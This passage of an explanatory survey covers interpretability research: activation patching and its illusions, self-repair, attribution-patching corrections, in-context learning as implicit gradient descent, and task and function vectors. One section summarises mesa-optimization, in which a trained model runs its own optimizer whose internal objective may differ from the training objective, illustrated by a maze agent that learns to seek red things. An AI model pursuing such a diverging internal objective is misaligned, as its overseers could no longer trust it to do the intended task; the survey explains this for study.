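Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2's name task. They used gradient descent to search for a direction that changed the answer when patched, and found one in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. The direction seemed to encode the position of the names. They accept that such a layer might instead hold two real representations that normally cancel out, but think this is unlikely in as many layers as their results would require. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further mechanistic tests, so the problem doesn't rule out patching directions.

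*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) offers a partial check. If a set of activations carries all of the changed input's influence on the output, patching the whole set reproduces the full difference between the two runs. If a patch along one direction changes the output by more than this, it must be producing an effect that the complete activations could not. The check would miss an illusory patch with a smaller effect.

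### Heads that seem to step in

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads appeared to take over, and they called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. They guessed that the model had learned to use backups because training randomly switched off parts of it.

This apparent self-repair makes important components look unimportant under ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from other work that compensation offsets about 70% of the loss. A component that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would then seem to add only 0.3.

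In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued that the compensating components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on after an ablation. In their account, removing the signal weakens this opposition, which makes the components look as if they are helping.

They tested this by varying the signal gradually. They set a main component to a "dose" λ, where +1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite prompt and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much some later component r contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

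E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

A negative slope γ_r makes the component a counterweight. In a Mistral model judging whether statements are true or false, one neuron has an own_r of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. It normally contributes −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, so it opposes the right answer. At λ = 0 it contributes −0.39. A researcher running an ablation study would measure an improvement of 0.40 and might call it repair, even though the neuron still opposes the right answer.

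Across four models, 68 of the 81 components tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. The fitted lines predicted the response at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but weaker evidence that it is linear, because interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the same points better.

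In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the line, all as counterweights. One negative name mover had a slope of −0.89, and the next steepest slope was −0.13. Two of the backup heads didn't measurably respond. So the new account seems convincing for the negative head and less so for the backups. The comparison isn't exact, because Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers and measured only direct effects on the output, whereas Ahmad and colleagues also counted effects through later heads.

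The slopes were partly visible in the weights. For each of the ten heads, the researchers calculated how well the name movers' output lined up with the head's query weights, without running the model. This alignment correlated at 0.82 with the size of the slope, so it can roughly rank the heads but can't show whether a head helps or opposes.

### Estimating patches with a gradient

Exact patching requires a separate run for each component, which is too slow for a full search of a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, which training uses to calculate how a small change in each number would affect the output. The estimate is ∇M · δ, where M is the output measure, ∇M is its gradient with respect to an activation, and δ is the change that the patch would make to that activation.

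This assumes that the output changes at the same rate throughout the patch. For example, suppose M(a) = 2a + a² and the patch moves a from 0 to 1. The true change is 3, but the gradient at 0 is 2, so the estimate is 2.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, published a diagnosis and a correction in June 2026. The largest part of the error is usually

½ δᵀHδ,

where H contains the second derivatives of M, which describe how the gradient itself changes. In the example this is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, exactly the missing amount. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component alone. Zhang and Wang found that the error depends on the curvature of the whole network after that component, which was 2 to 66 times larger and almost unrelated to it.

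They first divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, and treat a ratio above about 0.3 as a warning. (In the example, the ratio is 1/2.) They then calculate the correction for the flagged components, using one more backward pass for each. For large patches, they split the change into smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

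| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction can change which heads a researcher finds. Head 4.11, one of the previous-token heads in the name circuit, ranks 7th by exact patching but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moves it to 12th.

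But a single step made the Pythia estimates much worse, and on factual recall even five steps left errors of almost half the range. It seems sensible to shortlist components with attribution patching and then patch those exactly. Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the result of exact patching, including whatever is misleading about the choice of prompts.

### What a successful patch establishes

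A successful patch shows that an activation can affect the output for the prompts and comparison tested. When the patch replaces a whole component's activation, this is often strong evidence that the model was using the information there. Researchers have since used patching to find where a model represents a rhyme it has planned. Patching a single direction can also change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive, so further tests are needed to rule that out.

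Patching can locate the information behind a model's choice without revealing the algorithm that uses it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* applied patching to four open models reading Python code with comments or function names that contradicted what the code did. When the models predicted the code's output, the information that decided between the misleading words and the code's actual behavior was first at the changed words, then at a few tokens in the middle layers, and finally at the end of the prompt. These results don't explain how the models weigh a comment against the code.

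Activation patching also can't show that the weights would have failed to reveal the same mechanism. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes where information takes effect during a run, which activation patching finds, from where it originates in the parameters. Someone with only GPT-2's weights could probably have discovered that the name movers copy names, and later work has recovered parts of this circuit from components of the weights. To predict the full rule, that the model picks the name that appears once, they would have had to follow the signal through several layers of heads and the unexplained MLPs. Wang and colleagues needed thousands of runs to get as far as they did. The weights alone could not have given the answer "Mary", because it depends on who the prompt says gave the drink.

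## Learning a regression rule inside the forward pass

When GPT-2 answers "Mary", it picks a name from the prompt. Other prompts give examples of a rule, which the model has to work out before it can answer. If 1 goes with 2, and 2 goes with 4, then 3 presumably goes with 6, which isn't in the examples. Programmers usually find such a rule by training a small model on the examples. Several groups of researchers have proposed that a transformer can do the equivalent in its activations, without changing its weights.

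This would be a case of mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that itself runs an optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Good results alone therefore can't show that a model is a mesa-optimizer, and researchers have to find the optimization in its internal workings.

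Hubinger and colleagues worried that a model's internal objective could differ from the training objective. Suppose a program is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek red things instead, and in a maze with blue doors it would competently go to the wrong place. In the experiments below, the internal objective would only be to fit some numbers, which is harmless. The experiments are useful because they are simple enough for us to check whether the model contains a learning procedure.

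### A gradient step in one attention layer

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) tested the idea by training small transformers on prompts that contained pairs (x, y) followed by a new x. Most experiments used ten pairs, where each x was a list of ten numbers and each y was a single number. All pairs in a prompt followed one linear rule, y = w·x. The researchers drew new coefficients w for every prompt, so a model couldn't do well by memorising rules.

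Gradient descent finds w by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. With N pairs, the error is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and one step changes w to

w − (η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where η is the step size. If the first guess is w = 0, the step gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new x is then

w·x = (η/N) [y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + … + y_N(x_N·x)].

A linear attention head computes this when its keys are the x's in the prompt, its values are the y's, and its query is the new x. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weight matrices that pick out these parts of each token, and an output matrix that multiplies the result by η/N. A forward pass through this layer gives the same prediction as one step of gradient descent, without computing w.

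For example, let each x be a single number and let η/N be 0.2. The prompt contains (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new x is 3. The query's products with the two keys are 3 and 6, so the output is

0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6.

If the pairs are (1, −1) and (2, −2) instead, the same weights give 0.2 × (−1 × 3 − 2 × 6) = −3, which is again correct. The weights contain only the step size and the procedure for combining the examples, not the slopes 2 and −1.

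One step isn't always enough. If the prompt contains (1, 2) twice, the first step gives a slope of only 0.2 × (2 + 2) = 0.8. The first layer can also subtract from each y the part that this step explains, leaving 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 in each pair. A second layer can then take another step on these remainders, which adds 0.2 × (1.2 + 1.2) = 0.48 and brings the slope to 1.28. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that changing the data in this way is equivalent to changing the coefficients. Changing the data suits a transformer because each layer revises the vectors at every position.

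### What the trained networks had learned

The hand-built weights show that a transformer *can* run gradient descent. To find out whether training leads to the same solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer and compared it with the hand-built one.

The trained and hand-built models made almost identical predictions and responded in almost the same way to small changes in the new x. They also got worse together on inputs outside the training range. After correcting for an arbitrary scale factor, the researchers could see the match in the weight matrices. A model that used the average of the two sets of weights had the same error as either.

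This is strong evidence, although the result is less surprising than it may sound. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that the best possible single layer of linear attention for such data implements one step of gradient descent, so training that works well has to produce such a layer.

Models with more layers no longer matched plain gradient descent, and usually did better than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues described them well with a variant they called GD++, which also transforms the inputs before each step to speed up convergence. But GD++ has extra settings to tune, ten for a five-layer model, and averaging its weights with the trained ones now increased the error. The match was also worse with softmax attention, which standard transformers use, than with linear attention.

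These models also received each pair as a single token, which makes the task easier. When x and y were in separate tokens, a two-layer model first learned to copy each y to the position of its x. Its error then fell to that of one gradient step, not two, because it used the first layer for copying. A previous-token head in an induction circuit does similar copying.

### From regression exercises to next-token prediction

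Those networks were trained specifically to solve regression problems. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the same researchers, examines whether ordinary next-token prediction has the same effect. The sequences came from simulated systems, and in the simplest of these, each state is the previous state multiplied by a hidden matrix. This matrix changes from one sequence to the next, so the network must estimate it from the states so far to predict well.

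A single linear attention layer again learned a nearly exact gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues also reverse engineered deeper linear models, whose weights were so regular that a formula with 16 parameters could replace the 3,200 in each head. In a six-layer model, the formula reached almost the same error as the trained weights, but the researchers found it hard to interpret as an algorithm.

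The researchers used two probes to look for signs of the proposed algorithm. The first read the next state from the activations, with greater accuracy in later layers and with longer contexts. This is only weak evidence, because the same would probably happen in any model that gradually improves its prediction. The second probe was a more specific test. Gradient descent is slow when the examples vary much more in some directions than in others, and the proposed algorithm corrects for this by rescaling the current state. The probe could read the rescaled state increasingly well from layer to layer. Even so, probe results alone are not causal evidence that the model uses this algorithm.

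The evidence for standard softmax transformers comes from similar probes and two further results. First, as the context grew longer, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer models fell almost exactly as the proposed algorithm's errors did when it ran for three and seven steps. This agreement is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the models.

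Second, they replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the states had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first had little effect on the error. The first layer was binding neighbouring tokens, which requires softmax to pick out a particular position. An induction head also needs softmax in its second step, to pick out one earlier match. The later layers seem instead to combine all the examples to estimate a rule.

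The trained models could also solve regression problems that they had not been trained on, but their error briefly rose with the first few examples before it fell. This happened because they had learned to pair every token with the next one, so they treated each y as if it predicted the unrelated x that followed.

Whether this counts as mesa-optimization in the original sense is debatable. A single gradient step from zero is a fixed sum, which is hardly a search, and the network does not explicitly represent the squared error that the step reduces. Repeated steps that approach the best fit are closer to mesa-optimization. The small networks do show that training can store a general learning procedure in the weights, with the learned rule held in the activations.

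### Rewriting the context as a change to the weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) took a more general approach that doesn't depend on regression or linear attention. They considered an attention layer followed by an MLP and asked what change to the MLP's weights would have the same effect as the context.

Let a be the attention output at the current position when the context is missing, and let a + d be the output when it is present, so d is what the context adds. The first matrix of the MLP, W, then produces

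W(a + d) = Wa + Wd.

To get the same result from a alone, the matrix has to change by some ΔW for which ΔW a = Wd. One solution is

ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²,

because aᵀa = |a|², which cancels the denominator and leaves Wd. The rest of the MLP receives the same numbers as before and so gives the same output.

This change has rank one, meaning it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Dherin and colleagues prove that, of all the changes that work, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It has no effect on inputs at right angles to a. The formula fails only if a is zero.

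For example, let W be the two-by-two identity matrix, and let a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the context, the MLP's first matrix outputs (1, 1). Since Wd = (0, 1) and |a|² = 1, ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The patched matrix W + ΔW therefore has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by a gives the same output, (1, 1).

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. A second patch compensates for this by adding d to the MLP's final bias. Dherin and colleagues applied both patches to every layer of a ten-layer model trained on regression. The patched model without the context matched the original with the context to about one part in a million.

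### Why the change leaves nothing behind

Dherin and colleagues are clear that a prompt does not rewrite the model's weights. They call the update implicit because the hardware never computes it. An ordinary forward pass doesn't compute d either, since that would require running the attention layer a second time without the context. Similarly, a calculator that adds 3 to 2 gives the same answer as one rewired to add 3 to every input, even though its own wiring hasn't changed.

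The update also depends on the query token, the token at which the model is making its prediction. Suppose a different query in the same context has a = (0, 1) and d = (1, 0). The right output is again (1, 1), but the patch from the first query gives (0, 1), because the new a is at right angles to the old one. This query needs a different patch, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). No single changed matrix represents the context exactly for every query.

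The identity also holds for any weights, including a model's random weights before training. An untrained model can't learn a rule from examples, so the identity can't explain that ability. The identity still holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. In experiments by Dherin and colleagues, the implicit updates stabilized as the context grew in the attention model but not in the recurrent one. Both networks satisfy the identity, so this difference comes from what they compute. It may help explain why transformers learn better from context.

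Dherin and colleagues also show that the implicit updates from successive context tokens have the form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this follows from algebra, since any sequence of matrices can be written as W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i, and there is always some loss function whose gradient step is G_i. The form alone therefore doesn't show that the loss is related to the task. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the loss is the squared error on the examples. For a trained softmax model, their evidence is experimental. On regression problems, the implicit updates reduced the error much as fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights) did, and the implicit and fine-tuning updates pointed in similar directions.

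### Patches that work for more than one token

If one fixed patch could replace a context, a model could use it without rereading the prompt. Dherin and colleagues tried to approximate such a patch, which they call a thought patch. They computed the exact patch for each of several calibration queries, then found the single matrix that best reproduced all of their effects. When they used few calibration queries, the matrix worked well on those queries but poorly on others. As they increased the number from 1 to 100, its performance on 100 new queries approached its performance on the calibration set, and its outputs came close to the full model's. They tested this on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, so the result is little evidence of how well one patch could replace a page of instructions to a chatbot.

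Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the exact, token-by-token result to more realistic models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, deriving patches for the designs used in language models such as Gemma and Llama. They asked Gemma 3 to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. Then they generated the forecast again without the prompt, using a new weight patch for each token. In 32-bit arithmetic, every token matched the original. In a less precise 16-bit format, 87.5% of tokens matched, and a more numerically stable version of the patch raised this to 100%.

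The test confirms the algebra, but the method first runs the model on the full prompt to record the activations that the patches must reproduce, so it depends on the computation it replaces. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many patches would work equally well, and that in theory patching the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. Because the equation has so many solutions, it can't be used to identify which components of the model processed the prompt. The researchers also say that the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

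In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025), Innocenti and Achour independently extended the result to every prompt position and every layer, accounting for the normalization step that most transformers apply before the MLP. The update still has rank one at each position. They tested the result on small regression models and, like Dherin and colleagues, considered only one generation step at a time.

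### Does a language model learn this way?

An early paper, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022), made the strongest claim about real language models, describing in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Its argument starts from a similarity between gradient descent and linear attention. A gradient step on a linear layer adds a sum of products, each made of an error and an input, to the layer's weights. Linear attention applies a similar sum, made of values and keys, to the query. The paper also reported that in-context learning and fine-tuning behaved similarly on real tasks.

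This resemblance doesn't show that the values are errors. In von Oswald's regression layer, researchers could check that the values contained the part of each y not yet explained. In a language model, a value might contain the identity of a name or anything else useful to copy, and the sum would have the same form.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected more broadly that a model's ability to simulate gradient descent does not mean that it does so. The regression models were trained only on sequences of examples from one family of tasks, whereas language models develop in-context learning as a by-product of predicting ordinary text.

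One of their better arguments is that the hand-built step size includes 1/N, so weights designed for ten examples take steps of the wrong size when there are twenty. They also note that the hand-built query and key matrices would be over 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, while its real matrices are far less sparse. This doesn't seem decisive, because rotating the coordinates would fill the hand-built matrices with nonzero numbers without changing what they compute.

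A gradient step on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably, much more than when they fine-tuned the model on the examples with methods that can be sensitive to order. This variation rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but not a learning procedure that gives some positions more influence than others.

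After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA-7B scored between 36% and 49% on four classification tasks. It needed 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, about what in-context learning achieved with far fewer. The model's ten most probable next tokens also overlapped less between fine-tuning and in-context learning than between two orderings of the same prompt.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the language model itself, but weaker evidence against the idea that gradient descent fits some small model represented in the activations. Shen and colleagues tested one guess at where such a model might be by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, but they couldn't test every possibility.

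### The same examples in a prompt and in training

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference. Llama3-8B had to sort pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 into two classes with meaningless names, "Baz" and "Rud". When the pairs are plotted on a grid, a straight line separates the classes, and the researchers could vary its angle. They gave the model the same examples in the same order, either in the prompt or as training data, and then tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs.

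Accuracy was similar and improved at a similar rate as the number of examples increased, but the model made different mistakes. With examples in the prompt, it tended to give a new pair the same label as an earlier pair that shared one of its numbers. It also favoured boundaries close to the diagonal, as if the task were to decide which number was larger. Both tendencies were still visible after 200 examples of each class. The fine-tuned model had some biases of its own, but it favoured boundaries near the diagonal less strongly.

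When the labels in the prompt alternated between the two classes, starting with the first, the model labelled every pair it was then asked about as the first class, even pairs labelled as the second class in the prompt. It was continuing the sequence of labels and ignoring the numbers. A learner that fitted the relationship between numbers and labels would tend to get the given examples right. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect on accuracy, so the model could switch to something closer to the intended rule when the simple pattern was absent.

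By the middle layers, fine-tuning had also clustered the activations into two groups, one for each label, while in-context learning kept much more information about the individual numbers. Freezing the unembedding matrix during fine-tuning didn't prevent the clustering. Training only a small set of added parameters reduced it, but the activations still didn't look like those from in-context learning. Qwen3-8B showed a similar contrast, and two larger Gemma models showed the same biases in their in-context answers.

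Confavreux and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably helps the model infer the task using priors from its original training, and that literal gradient descent fits the results less well. This seems right for the models they tested, although their evidence that the activations explain the mistakes is only correlational. Their comparison also used full fine-tuning with a standard training method, so it doesn't rule out gradient-like steps in a few attention heads. Other work has found that a single activation can summarise a prompt's examples and specify which task the model should perform. Separate experiments give the model rewards instead of correct answers.

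### Architectures that update a matrix as they read

Some architectures have a temporary matrix that really does change with each token. In linear attention, the contributions of the context add up to

S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_t k_tᵀ,

and the head's output is S multiplied by the query. Because S doesn't depend on the query, the model can keep this one matrix and update it as it reads, with no need to store every earlier key and value. Softmax attention can't do this exactly, because its coefficients depend on the query in a more complicated way.

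Simple addition has a drawback when the prompt corrects itself. Take the traffic-light head from earlier, and suppose the prompt first pairs red with go (+1) and later pairs red with stop (−1). The sum is 0, so the head has no answer. DeltaNet, a design from *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, changes the matrix by one gradient step on its current error instead:

S_new = S − η(Sk − v)kᵀ.

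With η = 1, the matrix returns +1 for red and the new value is −1, so the error is 2. Subtracting that from +1 leaves −1, so the later statement replaces the earlier one.

In the 2023 paper on next-token prediction, von Oswald and colleagues went further with what they call a mesa-layer. At every token, this layer finds the matrix that best maps all the keys so far to their values, with a penalty on large entries. On their simulated systems, a two-layer model with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer predicted better than standard seven-layer transformers. In these designs the programmers built the learning rule into the architecture, so researchers don't need probes to infer that it is there. The matrix is still temporary and starts afresh with each new text.

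Someone with only the weights of the one-layer regression network could have read off its learning rule and step size, and so predicted how it would answer any set of examples, but they couldn't have known the slope that a particular prompt would supply. Nobody has yet identified a comparable rule in a language model's weights. The implicit update can't serve as one, because calculating it requires activations from the prompt in question.

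## Task vectors: which task to perform, held in one activation

A language model that reads "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" will usually continue with "dirty". During training, it learned which words are opposites, so unlike the regression networks, it needs the examples only to establish which task to perform. In 2023, two groups of researchers showed that a single vector can carry this information. When they put the vector into a prompt with no examples, the model often still gave opposites.

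### Copying one position of the residual stream

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the vector from the residual stream. They borrowed the name "task vector" from earlier work on directions in a model's weights, but theirs exist only in activations. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model some examples, such as "apple → red, lime → green", followed by a dummy query, "plum →".
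2. Copy the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer L.
3. Run the model on a new prompt that contains only the real query, "corn →".
4. At layer L, overwrite the arrow's vector with the copied one, and let the remaining layers finish.

The dummy query keeps the answer for corn out of the copied vector. The second prompt leaves out the examples so the later layers can't attend to them. L was chosen by trying different layers on separate data, and a middle layer worked best.

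The experiments covered seven models of that period and 18 simple tasks with one-token answers. With a task vector in place of the examples, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples, but they reached only 10–20% with neither. One task vector works for many queries, whereas the implicit weight update changes with every query token.

In another test, the examples stayed in the prompt but the vector came from a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a prompt that added "-ing", LLaMA performed the vector's task 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it did so 77% and 78% of the time. This is good evidence that the vector controls the task, although overwriting the activation at the arrow also erased any information about the first task stored there.

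### Adding up the outputs of ten heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the end of the prompt. These are the function-vector heads that turned out to matter more than induction heads for few-shot learning. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, the search went as follows:

1. For each head, average its output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
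2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer follow a rule.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this rise over prompts and tasks to get the head's average indirect effect. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.16 on one prompt and from 0.20 to 0.22 on another, the average is 0.04.
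5. Take the ten heads with the largest effects, and add up their average outputs for the task.

The sum is the task's function vector. The researchers added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows accuracy over six tasks, counting only queries that the model had answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | No examples | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
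|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Adding an average of the whole residual stream raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples only to 9.5%, so selecting the heads made a large difference. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences: after "When I think of x, I usually", it raised the rate at which GPT-J produced the opposite of x from zero to 61%. The vectors had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation that later layers have to carry out, rather than containing the answer.

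*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if it raises performance above the level without examples and close to the level with them. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors mostly met this standard, while GPT-J's function vectors met the first condition more clearly than the second.

### How the examples add up

In May 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how several examples combine into one function vector. To isolate a single example, they blocked the last token's attention to all the others and extracted a vector vᵢ. They then fitted a weighted sum,

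v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n,

with the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. In a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). Injecting the sum into a prompt without examples reproduced most of the real vector's effect. Some of this follows from the design of attention, since each head outputs a weighted average of values. But one set of weights wouldn't fit so well if the balance between examples changed greatly from prompt to prompt.

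The balance does change when some examples are ambiguous. "Put → put" could illustrate either copying or the past tense, whereas "go → went" can only be the past tense. The researchers built prompts of ten examples, three of them unambiguous. When they stopped the examples from attending to one another, those three received 32% of the attention, about an even share. With normal attention, they received 61%. Swapping queries, keys and values between the two conditions showed that most of the improvement in the function vector came from this change in attention, while changes in the values contributed less consistently.

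The regression layer gave more weight to examples whose x resembled the new x. In most of the ambiguous tasks, the Gemma model's preference for particular examples depended mainly on the examples and much less on the query.

### A vector that appears just before the answer

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that three Gemma 3 models do not build up a task vector gradually and keep it throughout the prompt. Their prompts marked each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:", and they extracted vectors from each of these formatting tokens.

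On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from the colon just before the answer worked better as the number of examples grew. Vectors from the other formatting tokens had almost no effect on most tasks. Yet a linear probe could identify almost perfectly which of the 14 tasks the model was doing from any of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary between the tasks may have helped the probe, but it remained accurate on a subset of tasks that shared a vocabulary.

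So information about the task is present long before it takes a form that can make another run perform the task. However, moving an activation from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer did partly restore the task. Li and colleagues moved only one position in one layer at a time, so they could have missed representations spread over several positions or layers.

When a prompt required a series of different tasks, the vector before the answer usually restored only the first task. Vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas between answers, but patching the commas alone didn't fully restore those tasks. The two simple tasks that transferred poorly were counting the colours or the fruits in a list. After 32 examples, their vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy the model achieved with the examples in the prompt.

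### What one vector cannot express

To explain such failures, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts like a single example made by mixing the examples in the prompt. In a one-layer model with linear attention, a single example (x, y) produces the estimated rule W = yxᵀ, up to a scale factor. This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of y.

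That rules out most tasks that run in both directions. To swap the case of letters, for example, W must turn x (for "a") into y (for "A") and y back into x. Both x and y are then multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. The model can copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't do any other two-way task.

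The researchers tested this prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples.

| Task | One way, examples | One way, task vector | Both ways, examples | Both ways, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The letter-case result is the clearest, because the model swapped case perfectly when the examples were in the prompt. With the vector instead, it produced the right letter, but the case was almost random. The translation result is weaker evidence, because the model often failed even with the examples.

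Copying and antonyms were the exceptions, with task-vector accuracies of 0.98 and 0.73. Antonyms fit the theory if the model represents opposites as roughly x and −x. A simpler explanation might be that the model learned "give the opposite" in training as a single two-way relation, so a vector only has to select it. The proof applies to linear attention, and the experiments can't show that a full language model fails for the same reason.

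Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, found another difficult case in identifying which part of a sentence is negated. Task and function vectors could make GPT-J and a Qwen3 model pick out the negating word, such as "not", in about 90% and 80% of test sentences. Accuracy was between 0% and 50% for the part that the word negates, even though they tested only sentences that the models had got right when given ten examples. Many of these answers were several tokens long, which may explain part of the difference.

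### The same task in another format

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors survived changes in the wording and layout of the prompt. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested larger changes by presenting seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. In Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

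They then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts used the same relation, whatever the format, and called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In each of the four models, the top five heads for concept vectors were all different from the top five for function vectors.

To compare the vectors, the researchers wrote prompts that began with antonyms, switched to English-to-French translation, and ended with a query such as "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability, and by how many percentage points, when they added an antonym vector.

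| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (as in "sucré"), +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vectors carried over the language or layout of the prompts they came from. Concept vectors were more consistent, but they usually had smaller effects and did almost nothing in prompts with no examples. They seem to strengthen a task already in the prompt but not introduce a new one. The heads with the most general representation of "antonym" therefore contribute little to making the model produce antonyms.

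### Finding the heads by what is unusual about them

Measuring average indirect effects takes a separate patched run for every head. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (September 2026), Adler, Byers and Crovella proposed a search that takes less compute. Over a large body of text, they measure the average attention each head gives from one type of token to another. They use these averages, which they call a mean field, to predict the head's output at the colon before an answer. They subtract this prediction from the head's average output on prompts for the task, select the ten heads with the largest differences, and use the sum of those ten differences as the function vector. Once the averages are available, the method needs one run per prompt and no shuffled examples.

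In GPT-J, the two searches had four to seven of their ten heads in common, and their vectors worked about equally well. In Gemma 2, they had only two or three in common. The table gives Gemma's accuracy on prompts without examples.

| Task | Average indirect effect | Mean field |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Capital of a country | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 0.27 | 0.37 |
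| Currency of a country | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.26 |

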